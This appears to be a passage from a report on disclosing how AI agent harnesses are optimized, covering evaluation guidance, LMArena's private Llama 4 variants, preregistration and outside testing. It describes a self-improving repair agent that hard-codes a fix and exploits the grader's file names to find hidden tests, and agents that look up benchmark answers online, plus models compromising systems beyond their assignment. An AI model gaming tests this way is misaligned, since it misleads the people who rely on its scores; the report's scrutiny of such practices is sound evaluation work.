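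| Feedback to the proposer | Full traces and test results | Full traces and test results |
| Versions scored | 21, in one search | 63, in three searches |
| Choice of winner | Highest search score, which is also the published score | Highest score on 40 validation repairs from other projects |
| Uses of held-out tasks | None available | Two: the starting and final harnesses, once each, on the benchmark's 100 repairs |
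| Starting harness's score | 50, or 55 if told the answer format | 55, told the answer format |
| Computing per repair | 10 times the starting harness's | 1.2 times the starting harness's |
| Proposer | The executor itself | A stronger model |
| Final code | Public | Available only to an outside reviewer |
| A benchmark not used in the search | From 55 to 68 | From 55 to 74 |

The second agent's score of 78 is a fair estimate of how it would do on more repairs like these. With 100 tasks, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 86. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends publishing such a range with almost every evaluation.

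The repair agent's score of 78 applies only to the tasks it practiced on. Its score of 68 on the other benchmark is the best evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar software. Running the projects' tests and voting over ten attempts account for the entire 13-point gain on that benchmark. The second agent scored 74 on the same benchmark. The 6-point difference could be luck, but the second agent also used less than an eighth of the computing, so it is probably the better choice for a company with varied software.

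The second agent's developers chose the winning version on one set of repairs and took the published score from another, so the luck involved in choosing didn't carry over to that score. Without this information, the score might look suspicious, because the agent scored three times as many versions as the first.

The repair agent wrote its own edits, while a stronger model wrote the second agent's, so only the repair agent's gain could be evidence of self-improvement. The repair agent's code is also public, so anyone can remove the hard-coded fix and the rule that exploits the grader's file names, then run the benchmark again. If the gains add up as before, the score would fall to 72. Readers who want to know whether the second agent contains anything similar have to trust the reviewer.

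### What current standards ask about optimization

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimization.

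The draft uses "performance optimization" for what other evaluators call elicitation. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With both, a reader could notice that the repair agent first opens the file named after the hidden tests. However, these materials describe the test runs, not the search that produced the harness.

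*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives outside evaluators more specific guidance on optimization. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union. The Network says evaluators who adjust prompts or settings over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. They should also record which settings they discarded and use separate data for the final score. The Network calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

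The Network suggests using a few items for exploration, 20% to 30% for the final score, and the rest for tuning. On an 89-task benchmark, this leaves only 18 to 27 tasks for the final score. Those tasks would be kept out of tuning, but a score of 70% would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points, too large to be informative. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and excludes agent evaluations from its formal scope, though it says many of the practices apply to them too.

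Most of the other proposals concentrate on the benchmark or the finished system. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for benchmark designers, who check whether each task requires the intended ability and whether the grader recognizes success. It also covers protection against contamination, such as a private test set. Such protection makes tuning harder but doesn't require entrants to explain how they developed their harnesses.

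The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2025, runs agents on shared infrastructure and reports cost next to accuracy. The researchers also used language models to help inspect transcripts, and found agents that looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during a test, but they don't show whether an agent's developers scored fifty earlier versions in private.

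The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has created a common format for results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows why one is necessary with the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, that differ because of the software that ran the test. Each record in the format describes one run, including who ran it, how they accessed the model, the settings and the results. It can also include the output for each question. For agents, it covers the tools and the software environment.

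A developer could use this format to publish a whole search, with one record for each version. The repository keeps repeated and conflicting runs, so the losing versions would remain visible next to the winner. But contributors decide what to upload, and if they submit only the winner, readers can't tell from the repository that there were twenty others.

Batzner and colleagues also accept incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, 78% of the results leave out at least one relevant detail of the setup, most often the output length or the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Developers who don't report these details are unlikely to volunteer the number of failed versions.

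Several proposals from 2026 address the harness directly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) provides a card whose minimum fields include the agent's tools, time limits, persistent memory, rules for retrying and stopping, and checks on the final output. The card would help readers understand why two agents with the same model get different scores, but its fields mostly describe the harness as it ran, not how the developers found it.

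*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes a seven-layer "Harness Card", apparently the same one, for omitting the harness version, the date of the experiments and the cost. The version matters especially for self-optimization, because a loop may produce dozens of harnesses with the same name.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard description of the harness that also covers changes made during a run. This would suit agents that write new tools while they work, because their harness may have changed greatly by the end. The proposal also gives a safety reason for disclosure. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised computer systems outside its assignment. With a production harness and system prompt, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setup. A risk score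 without a description of the harness could therefore badly overstate or understate the risk.

A developer who followed all of these proposals would describe the finished harness, its cost and the test conditions well. Only the international guidance comes close to requiring a history of the search, and it is mainly about evaluators who tune prompts, not developers who publish their own agents' scores.

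### Private variants on LMArena

The most public dispute about an undisclosed search involved models rather than harnesses. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place rating of 1417 for the Maverick model.

Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and later tested the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

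Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but many people thought the score described the model they could download. A disclosure in small print does little good if the score circulates without it, so the name of the exact version should appear next to the number.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena's testing practices. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a few companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. If the 27 variants had been equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high.

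The study also found large differences in access to the site's data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In the study's experiments, adding such data to a model's training improved its performance on similar prompts by up to 112% in relative terms.

LMArena rejected much of the criticism. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public, that all providers could use it, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. It also objected that one of the study's simulations treated a company's variants as equally good, when some models are better than others.

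A company that tests 27 variants and releases the best may well have found a better model, but outsiders can't tell from the winner's score alone how much of its lead is real. They could if LMArena published the number of variants tested and the spread of their scores, even without naming the variants.

The rule about public models should stop a company from getting a ranking for a model that nobody can use, but the company can still choose which model to release based on its private scores. After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena said it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. A leaderboard can remove most of the luck from the chosen model's score by ignoring the votes used to choose it and collecting new ones after its release. New votes wouldn't remove the effect of tailoring a model to voters' tastes, though, since the new voters would probably share those tastes.

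### Objections to disclosure

A company that has spent millions of dollars on its harness may not want to give it to competitors. This is a good argument against making it publish the code, but not against making it publish the rest of the record, because competitors learn very little from the number of versions or the starting harness's score. The company can also show the code to an outside reviewer, as the developers of the second agent did. ISED recommends a similar approach to sensitive details, giving different amounts of information to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers.

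If the company refuses even that, readers can't tell whether stored answers in the harness raised one of the scores. Good results on several unrelated benchmarks would make a benchmark-wide shortcut less likely, but they wouldn't rule out stored answers for one of them.

Publishing a harness can also expose test content to future models, which may train on its code and traces. The code may contain parts of questions or answers, and the traces almost certainly do. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its transcripts to reduce this risk. ISED argues that evaluators have to keep a large proportion of their test sets private, because developers can use published questions to generate practice material.

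It would be better to give the benchmark's organizers the complete code at once, and publish it when they replace the tasks, than to remove the benchmark's text from the code before publishing it. That text is often the evidence of a shortcut. If the organizers find a benchmark-wide shortcut, they can repair the tasks before other proposers learn about it.

Software can record most of the search automatically, so disclosure may be less work than small teams fear. Ursekar and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that saves every edit as a separate version, stores scores and traces in a database, and blocks further evaluations after the proposer has used its allotted eight. The system also blocks access to the test set, which the researchers score only at the start and the end.

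The records can also help the proposer. In the experiments, Claude Code improved average performance by 3% without the system's tools and by 8% with them. The tools did more than keep records, so the records may not account for the whole difference. But a proposer can use an organized history of what has failed.

Extra tests are the main expense of disclosure, but they cost much less than the search. At $1 per attempt, running the starting and final harnesses once each on another benchmark of 100 tasks costs $200, while twenty search rounds on as many tasks cost $2,000. The tests cost more if the final harness makes ten attempts per task, but readers then need the comparison even more. A team that can't afford the tests should write "not tested" instead of leaving the line out.

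The objection that nobody checks what developers report is harder to answer. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, each entry comes with a short description and usually a cost. The cost column is worth having, since on the public ARC-AGI-3 games one entry reports 99.0% for $400 and another reports 38.1% for $18,000. The description of a third entry mentions nine skills "mined from competition logs", which is a useful hint about its history. But a developer who wanted to hide that history could describe the agent differently.

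Disclosure is still somewhat useful even if no one checks it. Many misleading scores come from omission rather than lies, and developers who are asked to report the number of versions at least have to count them. A false answer is also easier to condemn than silence, particularly if a former employee or a published log later contradicts it.

### Registration and outside tests

When disclosure is voluntary, developers can leave out results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose registering a plan before the evaluation begins and reporting any departures from it along with the results. They borrow the idea from medicine and psychology, where researchers had often withheld unfavorable findings. Regulators in most countries now require drug companies to register their methods before a clinical trial.

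Carro and colleagues see similar incentives in AI, where a developer can choose the benchmarks, comparisons and measures that make its system look good. They point out that leading companies say very little in recent reports about why they chose particular benchmarks, or whether they also tested the model on others and left out the results.

The repair agent's developers could register the search tasks, the largest number of versions they intend to score, the rule for choosing the winner, and the benchmarks for the final test, without having to predict the agent's edits. If they later published only two of three planned results, readers would know to ask about the third. The developers could still change the plan for good reasons, for example by extending the search after a server failure, as long as they reported the change.

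Registration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can hardly recruit hundreds of patients in secret, but a developer can run an agent on a public benchmark in an afternoon and register the plan after seeing the score. Registration therefore works best when the final tasks are hidden or don't exist yet. A developer could register a frozen harness in June and agree to publish its score on the repair tasks collected for a benchmark in July.

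Outside testing gives stronger evidence about the result. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary program, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the program is initially testing how well models analyze images. The program therefore can't yet test a self-optimized repair agent.

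An outside tester with access to the harness can check much of the record directly by reading the code, measuring how much computing it uses, running the starting harness under the same conditions, and trying both harnesses on new tasks. The tester can't easily check how many versions the developers scored or what the proposer saw, because that happened on the developers' own computers. Even complete logs of one search could leave out an earlier one.

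Whether developers need to disclose how many versions they tried depends on what the score is meant to support. If an outside tester runs a frozen harness once on new tasks, a buyer can use that score without knowing the number. Luck in the search can't raise the score, though a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark still can. But if the developers claim that their optimizing method works, or that their agent is good at improving itself, the failed searches are part of the evidence.

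Outside tests are too expensive to run for every research result. For most papers, a complete record and public code would be a large improvement. Registration is worth the extra effort when a team wants to show that a method works, because it makes failed searches harder to hide. A hospital or government about to rely on an agent should have someone independent test it on new tasks and ask to see the code.
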